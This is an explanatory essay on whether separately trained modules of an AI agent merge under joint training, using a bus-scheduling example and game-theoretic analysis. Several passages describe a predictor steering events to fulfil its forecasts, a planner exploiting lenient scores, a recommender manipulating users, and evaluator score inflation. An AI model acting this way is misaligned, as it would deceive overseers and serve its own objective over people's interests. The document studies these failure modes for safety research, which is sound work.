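# Whether separately trained modules stay separate under further training

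## What a modular agent is and what merging would mean

A modular agent is an AI system made of several parts, each with its own job, that together choose actions. One part might propose plans, another forecast their results, and a third judge whether those results are good. Some AI safety researchers favour such designs because no single part pursues one goal across the whole system. But training often continues after the parts first work, and parts that started out separate may not stay that way.

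### How the parts learn

A module is a part of an AI system with its own parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), its own job, and defined inputs and outputs. Whatever one module passes to another, whether a number, a label, a text or a long vector, is the interface between them. Training works by pushing down a loss, a number that measures how badly the module does its job. The gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, so training takes a small step the opposite way, over and over:

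$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely.

In end-to-end training, developers train a whole system on the loss of its final output, with gradients passing back through every part. Joint fine-tuning starts from modules that already work and trains them further together, usually on a shared loss, meaning one loss whose gradient updates several modules. Developers can keep a module out of either kind of training by freezing it, which fixes its parameters, or by applying a stop-gradient to its output. A stop-gradient passes the output forward unchanged but lets no gradient back through it, so losses computed downstream from that output don't update the module.

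### A predictor, an evaluator and a planner

Suppose an agent schedules buses for a city. The planner reads the situation $s$ and writes a timetable $a$. The predictor reads both and forecasts the outcome $o$: waiting times, empty buses, cost. The evaluator reads an outcome and gives it a score, as close as possible to the rating $h$ that people would give. Each has its own loss:

$$L_{\text{pred}}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\phi(o\mid s,a)\right]$$

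$$L_{\text{eval}}(\psi)=\mathbb{E}\left[(v_\psi(o)-h)^2\right]$$

$$L_{\text{plan}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[v_\psi(\hat o)\right]$$

The predictor's loss falls when it gives high probability to the outcomes that followed in the city's records. The loss doesn't reward forecasts for being welcome or for nudging the city towards a particular timetable. The evaluator's loss falls when its score $v_\psi(o)$ gets closer to the human rating, and it doesn't reward generous scores or scores that make the planner's work easier. The planner's loss falls when the forecast outcome $\hat o$ of its timetable scores higher. This loss has no term for accuracy, and it reflects what riders think only as far as the evaluator's score does. A timetable that gets a mistakenly high score therefore lowers the loss as much as one that gets the same score by serving the city well.

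The planner's loss also depends on the parameters of the other two modules, since the predictor produces the forecast and the evaluator produces the score. Better timetables would lower the loss, but so would more optimistic forecasts or more lenient scoring. Keeping the modules separate means that only $\theta$ is updated in response to $L_{\text{plan}}$. The developer has to enforce this with a stop-gradient or by freezing the other modules, because the formula doesn't. If the developer removes that barrier, the same formula becomes a shared loss.

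Working systems come fairly close to this description. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of Dreamer, which learned more than 150 tasks, from robot locomotion to Minecraft. It has a world model that predicts the results of actions, a critic that estimates their value and an actor that chooses among them, each a network with its own loss. The previous version, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), already used separate losses to train an actor and a critic on the same imagined trajectories.

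Unlike the bus evaluator, Dreamer's critic has a target that moves whenever the actor changes, because it learns to predict the sum of future rewards under the actor's current behaviour. In the bus example, a rider's rating of a forty-minute wait doesn't depend on who drew up the timetable. Where to draw the boundaries between modules is also partly a matter of choice. Dreamer's world model contains an encoder, a sequence model, a reward predictor and other parts, which all learn end-to-end on one summed loss, so Dreamer is modular at the level of the world model, actor and critic but not within the world model.

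*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design. The policy (the part that picks actions), critic and world model are separate adapters, small sets of added weights, on one language model with 4 billion parameters. During training, the world model predicts what each candidate action would lead to, the critic values each predicted result, and the policy learns from how the candidates compare. After training, only the policy runs. Its success rate was 87.5% on a set of text-based household tasks, compared with 63.5% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. On a harder set of science tasks, it was 52.9%, compared with 39.3% for PPO.

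### The safety argument for separation

One argument for keeping modules separate is that bounded jobs give an AI system less reason to gather power than an open-ended goal does. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that even a very capable collection of AI services need not behave as one agent. His later essay on "open agencies" contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. A unitary agent keeps its goals and plans inside itself, where people may not be able to read them. In an open agency, generative models propose plans on request, separate critics help to select among them, and other systems carry out the chosen steps within budgets and deadlines. As Drexler points out, dividing the work this way doesn't make the models less capable. A very capable model could fill any or all of the roles, so whatever safety the arrangement has must come from the relations between roles.

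One of those relations is that the modules must pass their outputs to each other explicitly. The bus planner can't have a timetable's effects forecast and scored while the timetable exists only as activity inside the planner's network. The planner has to write out the timetable and the predictor has to write out a forecast, so a person can inspect both. Drexler says that other components must be able to interpret a plan as actions, and that people often can too. A plan that nobody can understand is at least a good candidate for rejection.

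The other part of the argument concerns steering. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and also has to forecast Brazil's results. The footballer can forecast accurately by predicting a defeat and then throwing the match. A predictor has a similar incentive to steer events if training rewards it for forecasts that come true after they have influenced the world.

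LawZero, a research organisation, works on a non-agentic predictor of this kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal version of its argument. The main requirement is "consequence-invariance", which means that the training objective and every update depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior (the predictor's starting assumptions), never on what happened after somebody used a prediction. Any agency the system needs goes into separate code that people can audit. That code also withholds an answer when the predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm compared with staying silent.

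Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor. Informally, this is because a predictor could do damage despite such a check only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Such patterns are rare among all possible predictors, and nothing in training favours them.

This is probably the most developed version of the argument, and it requires that outcomes not feed back into the predictor's updates during training. If they start to, the premise no longer holds, however good the predictor was earlier. Dreamer and the system of Gao and colleagues already violate it, because their world models learn from experience that the agent's own policy gathers, and that policy learned in part from the world model's predictions. Giving each module a separate loss is therefore not enough to meet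 the condition the proof needs.

### Why the planner may be an agent already

The planner is an obvious gap in the argument. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the earlier research plan for the same predictor, lists three properties of agents: intelligence, affordances (means of acting in the world) and goal-directedness. The bus planner gets something like a goal from its loss. It gets knowledge of the city from the predictor, and it gains affordances as soon as someone runs the buses by its timetables. The assembled system has all three properties, even if each is in a different box on the diagram.

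*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a causal definition that supports the same conclusion. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Suppose riders begin switching to bicycles whenever fares rise. The predictor learns this from new records, and the planner, after more training against the new forecasts, produces different timetables. Under this definition, a finished policy that can no longer adapt is generally not an agent, but a policy together with the process that trains it is, so a planner that is still being trained qualifies.

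In one experiment, a planning policy absorbed almost everything that the world model and critic contributed on the tested tasks, and could then act nearly as well without them. Gao and colleagues took the policy partway through training and used the other two modules to label the best candidate action at 8,042 decision points. One pass of training on those labels, with no task reward, raised the success rate of the policy acting alone from 57.1% to 65.3%. Using the world model and critic to choose among candidates at every step had given 66.4%. Training on labels from a majority vote among the policy's own candidates produced no gain.

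Defenders of separation concede a fair amount of this. Drexler accepts that people could combine AI services into a unitary agent, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it. LawZero notes that its safety case doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

So separation probably doesn't prevent the whole system from being an agent, but it may still provide a forecast and a score that nobody has tuned to suit the planner. For example, if the planner finds a timetable that scores well because it cancels every route people complain about, an accurate predictor still lists the cancelled routes, and a person can see them. This is less protection than the diagram seems to show, and it lasts only as long as the predictor keeps predicting and the evaluator keeps evaluating.

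### Three senses of merging

"Merging" could mean several easily confused things here. The worry about modular agents concerns merging between parts that remain physically distinct. This differs from "model merging", a deliberate, one-off operation in which engineers average the weights of two or more networks to get a single network.

Objectives merge when the updates to all modules come to optimize the same function. For example, if $J$ is riders' approval of the bus service, the objectives have merged when $\phi$, $\psi$ and $\theta$ all move in the direction that raises $J$. Evidence of merging comes from which losses are used in training, which parameters each loss updates, and the combined effect of the updates.

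When functions merge, modules stop doing their named jobs and do whatever helps the whole agent perform better. The predictor's forecasts of waiting times might get worse while the buses run better. The natural check is to measure each module's own loss on fresh data.

Decisions have merged when the system behaves as one agent that chooses actions for one goal. An observer who knows the goal can then predict what the system will do, including after something in the city changes.

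None of the three guarantees the others. If the bus agent's developers fine-tune all three modules on riders' approval, the modules' objectives merge by construction. But if approval rises whenever forecasts get more accurate, the shared gradient pushes the predictor towards accuracy, and it keeps forecasting much as before. Whether a shared loss has this effect depends on the task.

A module can also take on part of another's function while each keeps its own loss. Suppose the predictor always underestimates delays on one bridge, and the planner is scored on real journeys instead of forecasts. The planner will learn to allow ten extra minutes for the bridge, so it now does some of the forecasting. This is a mild case of functions merging while objectives stay separate.

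A common objective needn't produce a single decision-maker either. Two friends who want only to meet share an objective, but they may still wait at different stations. Kenton and colleagues discuss a formal case, the assistance game, in which a human and a robot have the same utility (the quantity each tries to maximise) but only the human knows what the human prefers. They treat the human and the robot as two agents. Their algorithm for finding agents identifies the two as one agent, which they count as an error to fix in later work.

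Modules could also lose their separate jobs without together forming an agent. After joint fine-tuning on winter data, the predictor's output might have become a private code between the modules that happens to produce good winter timetables. In July that code could be useless, and the resulting timetables too muddled for any single goal to explain.

The opposite case, where decisions merge while the losses and the jobs stay separate, matters most for safety. Kenton and colleagues model a one-step actor and critic. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and its utility is $-(R-Y)^2$, where $R$ is the real reward and $Y$ is the prediction for the action taken. The actor's utility is $Y$. Neither maximises $R$, but if the rewards change, the critic learns the new ones and the actor follows the new predictions, so from outside the pair appears to seek reward.

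Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalise this impression in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They prove that a simpler causal model, with one agent that maximises $R$ directly, is a valid abstraction of the two-part system, meaning that it gives the same predictions for the variables it keeps, including under the interventions it covers. Inspecting modules one at a time can therefore miss an incentive that appears in the single-agent model. A standard graphical test, applied to the two-part system, suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state of the world, whereas the agent in the simpler model does have one.

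The theorem relies on parts that respond to one another. Jørgensen and colleagues also show, under some technical conditions, that a group whose parts never adjust to anything can't form a non-trivial agent in their sense. If every module of the bus agent were frozen, it would be such a group. It would still issue the timetables it had learned to issue, but it would stop learning.

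## When separate losses add up to one objective

Modules can end up training towards one objective even if nobody writes it down. The bus planner and the predictor have different losses, but each loss can depend on what the other module currently does. We can use a test from calculus to check whether their combined updates amount to descent on a single function.

### Training as a game between modules

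Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, treated networks that learn side by side on different losses as players in a game. In a differentiable game, player $i$ controls its own parameters $w_i$ and has a loss $\ell_i(w_1,\dots,w_n)$, which may depend on everybody's parameters and must be smooth enough to differentiate twice. Each player changes only its own parameters, and only to lower its own loss. Stacking the players' gradients gives the simultaneous gradient:

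$$\xi(w)=\left(\nabla_{w_1}\ell_1,\ \dots,\ \nabla_{w_n}\ell_n\right)$$

Training moves the whole system a small step along $-\xi$. The best-known case is the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes fake images and another is trained to spot them.

With only one loss, $\xi$ would be the gradient of that loss and training would go downhill on it. With several losses, there is in general no reason to expect $\xi$ to be the gradient of anything. The way to find out is to look at the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how each entry of $\xi$ changes when each parameter changes:

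$$\mathbf{J}_{\alpha\beta}=\frac{\partial \xi_\alpha}{\partial w_\beta}$$

The interesting entries pair a parameter of one module with a parameter of another. One such entry shows how much the planner's parameter alters the slope that the predictor trains on. Its mirror image across the diagonal shows how much the predictor's parameter alters the planner's slope. Any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part, whose mirror-image entries are equal, and an antisymmetric part, whose mirror-image entries are opposite:

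$$\mathbf{J}=\mathbf{S}+\mathbf{A},\qquad \mathbf{S}=\tfrac12(\mathbf{J}+\mathbf{J}^{\mathsf T}),\qquad \mathbf{A}=\tfrac12(\mathbf{J}-\mathbf{J}^{\mathsf T})$$

If $\mathbf{A}$ is zero everywhere, the modules form a potential game. A single function $\phi$, the potential, has $\xi$ as its gradient, so all the modules descend $\phi$ even though each has its own loss.

If $\xi$ is the gradient of a smooth function $\phi$, then $\mathbf{J}$ is symmetric, because its mirror-image entries are the same second derivative of $\phi$ taken in two different orders, and the order doesn't matter. Conversely, if $\mathbf{J}$ is symmetric and the parameters can take any real values, then $\xi$ is the gradient of some $\phi$. We can find $\phi(w)$ by adding up the slope along a path from a fixed starting point to $w$. Symmetry guarantees that every path gives the same total, just as the height gained between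 two points on a hill doesn't depend on the route.

At the other extreme, $\mathbf{S}$ is zero, and Letcher and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian. For example, if the losses are $xy$ and $-xy$ and the steps are small enough, the two players circle the origin forever without getting closer to it. Most games mix the two kinds of behaviour. *MultiLRSGA* (2026), a method for games with several players, builds on the same decomposition.

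### Two modules with one parameter each

The smallest useful example has two modules with one parameter each, $x$ for the first and $y$ for the second:

$$\ell_1=\tfrac12x^2+axy,\qquad \ell_2=\tfrac12y^2+bxy$$

Zero is the best setting for each module's job considered alone, so $\tfrac12x^2$ and $\tfrac12y^2$ measure how far each has drifted from it. The number $a$ sets how strongly the second module's setting tilts the first module's loss, and $b$ does the same in the other direction. The simultaneous gradient and the Jacobian are:

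$$\xi=(x+ay,\ y+bx),\qquad \mathbf{J}=\begin{pmatrix}1&a\\ b&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Take $a=b=0.5$. The Jacobian is symmetric, and the hidden function is

$$\phi=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2+\tfrac12xy$$

The derivatives of $\phi$ are $x+0.5y$ and $y+0.5x$, which are the two updates. But $\phi$ is not the loss of either module, nor is it the sum of their losses, which would contain $xy$ where $\phi$ has $\tfrac12xy$.

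Now take $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$. The mixed second derivative of $\phi$ would have to be both 0.5 and $-0.5$, so there is no function whose slope both modules follow. Training still brings the pair spiraling in to $(0,0)$, and $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2$ falls the whole way. So steady improvement on some overall measure isn't evidence that the modules share such a function.

With $a=0.5$ and $b=0$, the second module influences the first but not the reverse. The mixed derivative would have to be both 0.5 and 0, which again rules out a common function. The second module moves toward $y=0$ whatever the first one does, and the first adjusts to the current value of $y$. Defenders of separation want roughly this arrangement, with a predictor that learns from fixed records and a planner that adapts to the predictor's forecasts.

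An asymmetric Jacobian doesn't settle the matter, though. Suppose $a=0.5$ and $b=0.25$. Doubling $\ell_2$ leaves the second module's best setting where it was and only makes its steps twice as long. After the doubling, the two updates are the derivatives of $\tfrac12x^2+y^2+\tfrac12xy$. The same trick works for any unequal $a$ and $b$ of the same sign, with $|b|$ as the weight on the first loss and $|a|$ as the weight on the second:

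$$\phi=\tfrac12|b|x^2+\tfrac12|a|y^2+|b|a\,xy$$

Letcher and colleagues give the general condition for separate losses to act as one objective, which goes back to the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley. There must be positive weights $c_i$ such that, once each player's loss is multiplied by its weight, the mixed derivatives match for every pair of players. No such weights exist if a pair's original mixed derivatives have opposite signs or if only one of them is zero. Two modules with different learning rates can therefore be descending one function even though a check of the Jacobian that ignores the weights can make it look as if they aren't.

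Three modules are harder to reconcile than two, because the same three weights have to work for all three pairs. Let $a_{ij}$ be the tilt that module $j$ gives to module $i$'s loss. If every $a_{ij}$ is nonzero, then $a_{12}a_{23}a_{31}$ must equal $a_{21}a_{32}a_{13}$ for suitable weights to exist. A predictor, an evaluator and a planner would satisfy this condition only by design or by coincidence.

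*An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) studies games that only approximately have a potential, and measures how far they are from having one by the mismatch between mixed second derivatives. A pair with $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.01$ has no common function, but for most purposes it is hard to distinguish from the one-way pair.

Two modules can share a common function without affecting each other's training. If $a=b=0$, the Jacobian is symmetric and the pair descends $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2$. By the same reasoning, a separately trained chess program and spam filter together descend the sum of their losses. Even direct opponents can share a potential. In one example from Letcher and colleagues, the players' losses are $x^2+y^2$ and $-(x^2+y^2)$, and together they descend $x^2-y^2$. We therefore learn little from the existence of $\phi$ until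 we look at its cross term, which makes one module's update depend on the other's setting.

### Training both modules on the sum

Suppose the developer now fine-tunes both modules on one shared loss, the sum of the two:

$$\ell_1+\ell_2=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2+(a+b)xy$$

The first module's gradient becomes $x+(a+b)y$ and the second's becomes $y+(a+b)x$. The new term in the second module's gradient, $ax$, is the derivative of the first module's loss with respect to $y$. Each module's gradient now includes its effect on the other's loss as well as its own. For the bus evaluator, one such effect is that generous scoring lowers the planner's loss.

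| $a$ | $b$ | Common function with separate losses | Coupling after summing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2+\tfrac12xy$ | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | $\tfrac12x^2+y^2+\tfrac12xy$, after doubling $\ell_2$ | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | none | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | none | 0 |

The one-way pair shows the largest qualitative change, because $x$ had no effect on the second module before and now it does. In the opposed pair, the interaction raises one module's loss by as much as it lowers the other's, so it cancels in the sum, and joint training makes the two modules independent. A shared loss always gives modules a common objective, but it doesn't always make them more dependent on each other.

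When $a=b=0.5$, the sum is $\tfrac12(x+y)^2$, which is zero whenever $y=-x$. If the pair starts at $(1,0)$, training on separate losses takes it to $(0,0)$, where both modules have their own best settings. Joint training stops at $(0.5,-0.5)$. Neither module has its own best setting there, but their errors cancel, so the gradient of the shared loss is zero.

A stop-gradient would remove the added term $ax$ from the second module's update, but not $b$. For instance, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* describes the second version of Dreamer, which holds the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their gradients never reach it. But the world model trains on experience that the actor gathers, so the actor's parameters still affect the world model's loss through the data. The actor and the world model therefore influence each other despite the blocked gradients.

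### Losses built to align and losses built to oppose

Some developers want separate losses to add up to one objective. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tuning systems made of several language models, search tools and other components, where gradients often can't pass from one component to the next. Each component gets its own local reward. The method requires that an output with a higher local reward than another also lead to better expected performance of the whole system.

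To learn these local rewards, the method runs the system as far as one component, samples two candidate outputs from it, and runs the rest of the system on each. It marks the candidate that leads to the better final result as preferred, and trains the local reward on many such pairs. Each component can then be improved against its local reward with whatever technique suits it, such as reinforcement learning for a model's weights or a search over wordings for a prompt. Across five systems, including one for product recommendation and one for medical analysis, the method beat strong baselines by 11.92% on average.

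Each component has its own reward, but together they have in effect one objective, as in a potential game, because whatever improves a component's local reward is supposed to improve the same global score. Counting the losses alone would make the system look separated. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their algorithm reaches a point where no change to a single component would help, though changing two at once still might.

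When one component changes, the same output from an earlier component can lead to a different final result, and later components receive unfamiliar inputs. The local rewards become outdated, so the method keeps refitting them on small batches of new comparisons. It accepts a change only if the global score rises on a validation set. Because these systems needed continual refitting to keep the separate losses aligned, they are mild evidence against the idea that such losses become aligned by themselves.

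Developers can also train modules to oppose each other. *Smooth markets* (Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which every interaction between two players is zero-sum, so that one player's gain from it is exactly the other's loss. The pair with $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$ is a tiny example. The paper shows that such games can be analyzed with ordinary gradient methods, whereas there is little hope of understanding or controlling many-player games in general. So a system without a common function is not necessarily unpredictable. Zero-sum training doesn't suit the bus agent very well, however, because an accurate forecast usually helps the planner. A developer who set the planner and predictor against each other over accuracy would lose some of the benefit of having a predictor.

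### Keeping feedback separate

The Jacobian test concerns where updates lead. Another question is whether the updates themselves tie modules together. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) introduces this question with a burrito shop, where Colette heats the tortillas, Remy adds the meat and Alfredo wraps. When the meat makes customers ill and they leave angry reviews, Remy should change what he does, but Colette and Alfredo shouldn't, because their skills are still good for the quesadillas the shop also sells. If everybody reacts to the same bad review, Colette may stop heating tortillas and have to relearn it later.

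Chang and colleagues call two modules independent if knowing one doesn't help to compress a description of the other. A learning system has *dynamic modularity* if its modules are independent after an update, given the modules before the update and the record of what they did. They prove that a system keeps this property throughout learning if and only if its modules start out independent and the feedback signals that update them are independent given that same information. Starting each network from different random weights satisfies only the first condition.

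The definition relies on shortest descriptions, which no program can compute in general. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the whole learning algorithm as a causal graph and looking for hidden quantities that feed into more than one module's update. A developer can do this before any training, since the algorithm's structure is known.

They applied the test to reinforcement learning with a discrete set of actions, treating the function that rates each action as a module:

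- All policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, fail. The probabilities must add up to one, so every action's update contains the same normalising sum.
- Temporal-difference methods that look several steps ahead fail as well, because a shared sum of later returns enters the updates for different steps.
- Single-step temporal-difference methods, which compare an action's estimated value with the next reward plus the next estimate, pass as long as the sequence of decisions contains no cycles. To be dynamically modular they also need separate parameters for each action, which excludes the usual deep Q-network.

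In the smallest experiment, an agent learned to choose actions A, B and C in order, then trained further on a task where only the last choice had to change. One method that passes the test gives each action its own network, and the networks bid in an auction for the right to act. This method adapted 13.9 times more efficiently than PPO, a policy-gradient method, although the two had learned the original task about equally fast. It also adapted faster in all nine transfer tasks that Chang and colleagues tried.

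The auction may adapt faster than ordinary PPO mainly because it uses separate networks, rather than because of independent feedback. To test this, Chang and colleagues gave PPO a separate network for each action. This version adapted faster than ordinary PPO but more slowly than the auction, and in the three-step task it seemed to unlearn its correct early choices and then relearn them. In another experiment, agents learned one task, switched to a second and then returned to the first. PPO with separate networks did as well as the auction in this experiment, and both were far faster than ordinary PPO. So independent feedback probably helps, but separate networks seem to have been enough in the second experiment.

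The theory has limits that matter for larger agents. Its equations hold only up to a constant, so they describe ever longer programs, not any particular network. Its conclusions about named algorithms cover only discrete actions, and the experiments used toy tasks. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only a single update. Chang and colleagues say that over many updates the modules stop being independent, even in a method that passes the test, and that the parts of a learner should be expected to learn to work together.

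The test also doesn't detect a common objective. In the two-module example with $a=b=0.5$, each module's gradient can be calculated directly from the current values of $x$ and $y$, with no hidden quantity in common. The pair therefore appears to pass, even though the two modules together descend a single function.

### Does end-to-end training make one agent?

One conjecture from online discussion of Drexler's AI services is that if a network of services can be written as a stochastic computation graph, then training it end to end by approximate backpropagation makes it equivalent to some agent that maximises a utility function. This is a stronger claim than any above. An example of such a network is a language model that feeds a keyboard corrector, a translator and several text classifiers, with the errors of every product flowing back into the language model.

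Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, define the object in question. It is a graph without cycles, in which some nodes are inputs (including the parameters), some are fixed functions of earlier nodes, and some are random draws whose probabilities depend on earlier nodes. Certain nodes are costs. For a parameter $\theta$ that meets some differentiability conditions, their main theorem gives the gradient of the total expected cost:

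$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c c\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_w \hat Q_w\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(w)+\sum_c\frac{\partial c}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

Here $w$ runs over the random draws that $\theta$ affects without another random draw in between, and $\hat Q_w$ is the sum of all costs downstream of $w$. The first part makes a draw less likely in proportion to the costs that followed it. The second part is ordinary backpropagation through the functions that aren't random.

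So half of the conjecture is right. If the developer uses this gradient, every parameter in the network is trained to reduce the same function, the expected total cost. This also holds when modules exchange text. Suppose the bus planner generates its timetable by sampling words. Gradients can't pass through the sampled words, but the first part of the formula needs only the planner's probability for those words and the costs that came afterwards. A shared loss can therefore train both modules even when people can read what passes between them.

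Policy-gradient methods usually discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and the correct gradient also multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed implementations of eight popular algorithms, including PPO, and found that they omit this multiplication. They then proved that the resulting basic update, which only approximates the correct gradient, need not be the gradient of any function.

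Their proof uses the mixed-derivative test. An agent makes two decisions in a row and gets a reward only if it chooses correctly both times. With probabilities $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and $\sigma(\theta_2)$ of choosing correctly, the update is

$$\big(\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma(\theta_2),\ \ \sigma(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)\big)$$

The example's two cross derivatives differ by $(1-\gamma)\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$, which is never zero when $\gamma<1$. But the example is a weaker objection to the conjecture than it looks, because dividing the first entry by $\gamma$ turns the pair into the exact gradient of $\sigma(\theta_1)\sigma(\theta_2)$, the chance of getting the reward. The agent is still increasing a single sensible objective, but it moves more slowly along $\theta_1$.

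In another of their examples, a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing a particular action in every state, and $\gamma$ is zero. The discounted return is $2p-1$ and the undiscounted return is $198p-99$, so by either measure the agent should raise $p$. But the update lowers $p$ at every step, and the returns fall towards $-1$ and $-99$, the worst possible values. Because there is only one parameter, the update must be the gradient of some function, but not of the reward that the developer chose.

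### One function in training and one goal in action

The other half of the conjecture is that the trained network is equivalent to a utility-maximising agent. In a weak sense this is true of everything because, as Jørgensen and colleagues note, anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. But that function doesn't help predict behaviour. The conjecture is interesting only if an observer can use the utility function to predict what the network will do in new circumstances.

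Training a network on one function doesn't guarantee that it is an agent. End-to-end training adjusts the language model and its products to reduce one sum of errors. If people start to use new slang after training ends, the errors rise, but the network keeps correcting and translating as before instead of adapting to reduce them. Under the definition from Kenton and colleagues, the network better qualifies as an agent while it is still training, so the conjecture is more plausible for systems that never stop training.

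The reverse can also happen, with a single goal in action and no common function in training. Take the one-step actor and critic again, this time with two actions. The actor picks the first with probability $p$, the critic predicts rewards $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the real rewards are $r_1$ and $r_2$:

$$\ell_{\text{actor}}=-\big[p\,q_1+(1-p)\,q_2\big]$$

$$\ell_{\text{critic}}=\tfrac12\big[p\,(q_1-r_1)^2+(1-p)(q_2-r_2)^2\big]$$

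Raising $q_1$ changes the actor's slope at a rate of $-1$. Raising $p$ changes the critic's slope for $q_1$ at a rate of $q_1-r_1$, which shrinks to zero as the critic becomes accurate. No fixed positive weights can make these two rates match, so the losses share no common function, even after reweighting. When the critic is nearly accurate, the actor and critic are again the one-way pair. The proof from Jørgensen and colleagues shows that such a pair can still be modelled as a single agent, so a developer who runs the Jacobian test and finds no common function would be wrong to feel reassured.

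A similar gap appears in an example that Kenton and colleagues discuss, where a content recommender maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Researchers had proposed this design so that the recommender would have no incentive to change people's opinions, since it never trains on actual clicks. But if developers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the predictions, and the recommender's policy changes with them. Under that reading, the recommender is influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though the user model is trained only to predict clicks.

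Deciding whether a system acts on one goal therefore requires evidence about its behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on how much pollution to allow. They changed what citizens wanted and tested whether a model that treated each country as a single agent could predict the new pollution levels. When countries took the median vote, the model's error was 88.6% lower than that of a baseline that assumed nothing would change. Under a more elaborate voting rule, it was 95.0% lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the single-agent model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. Citizens had their own preferences in all three cases, but the rule for combining their votes differed. A comparable experiment on a modular agent would change what one module has learned or what it trains on, let the others adapt, and test whether a single goal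 predicts the new behaviour better than a description of the separate parts.

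## How a shared loss changes what a module does

To see what a shared loss does to the modules' separate jobs, suppose the developer of the bus agent removes the stop-gradient that kept the planner's loss away from the other two modules. For a single timetable, that loss is $-s$, where $s=v_\psi(\hat o)$ is the evaluator's score for the forecast outcome. The chain rule carries the loss back into the evaluator's parameters $\psi$ and then into the predictor's parameters $\phi$:

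$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{plan}}}{\partial \psi}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{plan}}}{\partial s}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \psi}=-\frac{\partial s}{\partial \psi},\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{plan}}}{\partial \phi}=-\frac{\partial s}{\partial \hat o}\,\frac{\partial \hat o}{\partial \phi}$$

Gradient descent moves the evaluator's parameters in whatever direction raises the score. The predictor's parameters move so that its forecasts look more like outcomes the evaluator scores highly. Neither the human rating $h$ nor the city's records appear in the formula.

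### Score inflation in the evaluator

Developers would normally keep the evaluator's own loss as well, which pulls the score back towards the truth. Let $t$ be the true value of an outcome, meaning the average rating that people would give it, and let the planner's loss enter with weight $\lambda$. The evaluator then minimises

$$\tfrac12(s-t)^2-\lambda s$$

The derivative is $s-t-\lambda$, which is zero at $s=t+\lambda$. With $t=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the evaluator reports 2.5.

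The error equals $\lambda$, so at $\lambda=5$ the evaluator gives a score of 7 to an outcome worth 2. If the developer drops the evaluator's own loss, only $-\lambda s$ is left. It has no minimum, so the score $s$ climbs until training ends or it reaches the top of its scale.

Keeping the evaluator's own loss limits the error but can't remove it. That loss is a squared error, so its slope is zero when the score is exactly right, and even a tiny push from the planner's loss moves the score. The pull back towards $t$ grows only as the error grows. A developer can strengthen this pull by multiplying the evaluator's own loss by a number $\beta$, which changes the score to $s=t+\lambda/\beta$. With $\beta=10$, the score is 2.05, which is still too high.

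An error of 0.5 on every outcome would do little harm, since the planner would still rank timetables in the same order. (It would matter if the city automatically ran any timetable that scored above 2.4.) But the error is unlikely to be uniform. The evaluator's own loss acts on outcomes that people have rated, while the planner's loss acts on outcomes that the planner's timetables lead to. If outcomes of one kind make up a share $r$ of the rated ones and a share $q$ of the planner's, the evaluator minimises $\tfrac r2(s-t)^2-\lambda qs$, and the score becomes

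$$s=t+\lambda\,\frac{q}{r}$$

Suppose cancelling unpopular routes is worth 2, and accounts for 5% of the rated outcomes but 40% of the planner's. With $\lambda=0.5$, its score is 6. An ordinary timetable worth 3, which accounts for 40% of both, scores only 3.5. The planner therefore cancels routes more often, which raises $q$ and pushes the score up further. The formula assumes that the evaluator can set a separate score for each kind of outcome, which a real network can only partly do, but it still seems right that inflation is worst for outcomes that the planner produces often and humans rarely rate.

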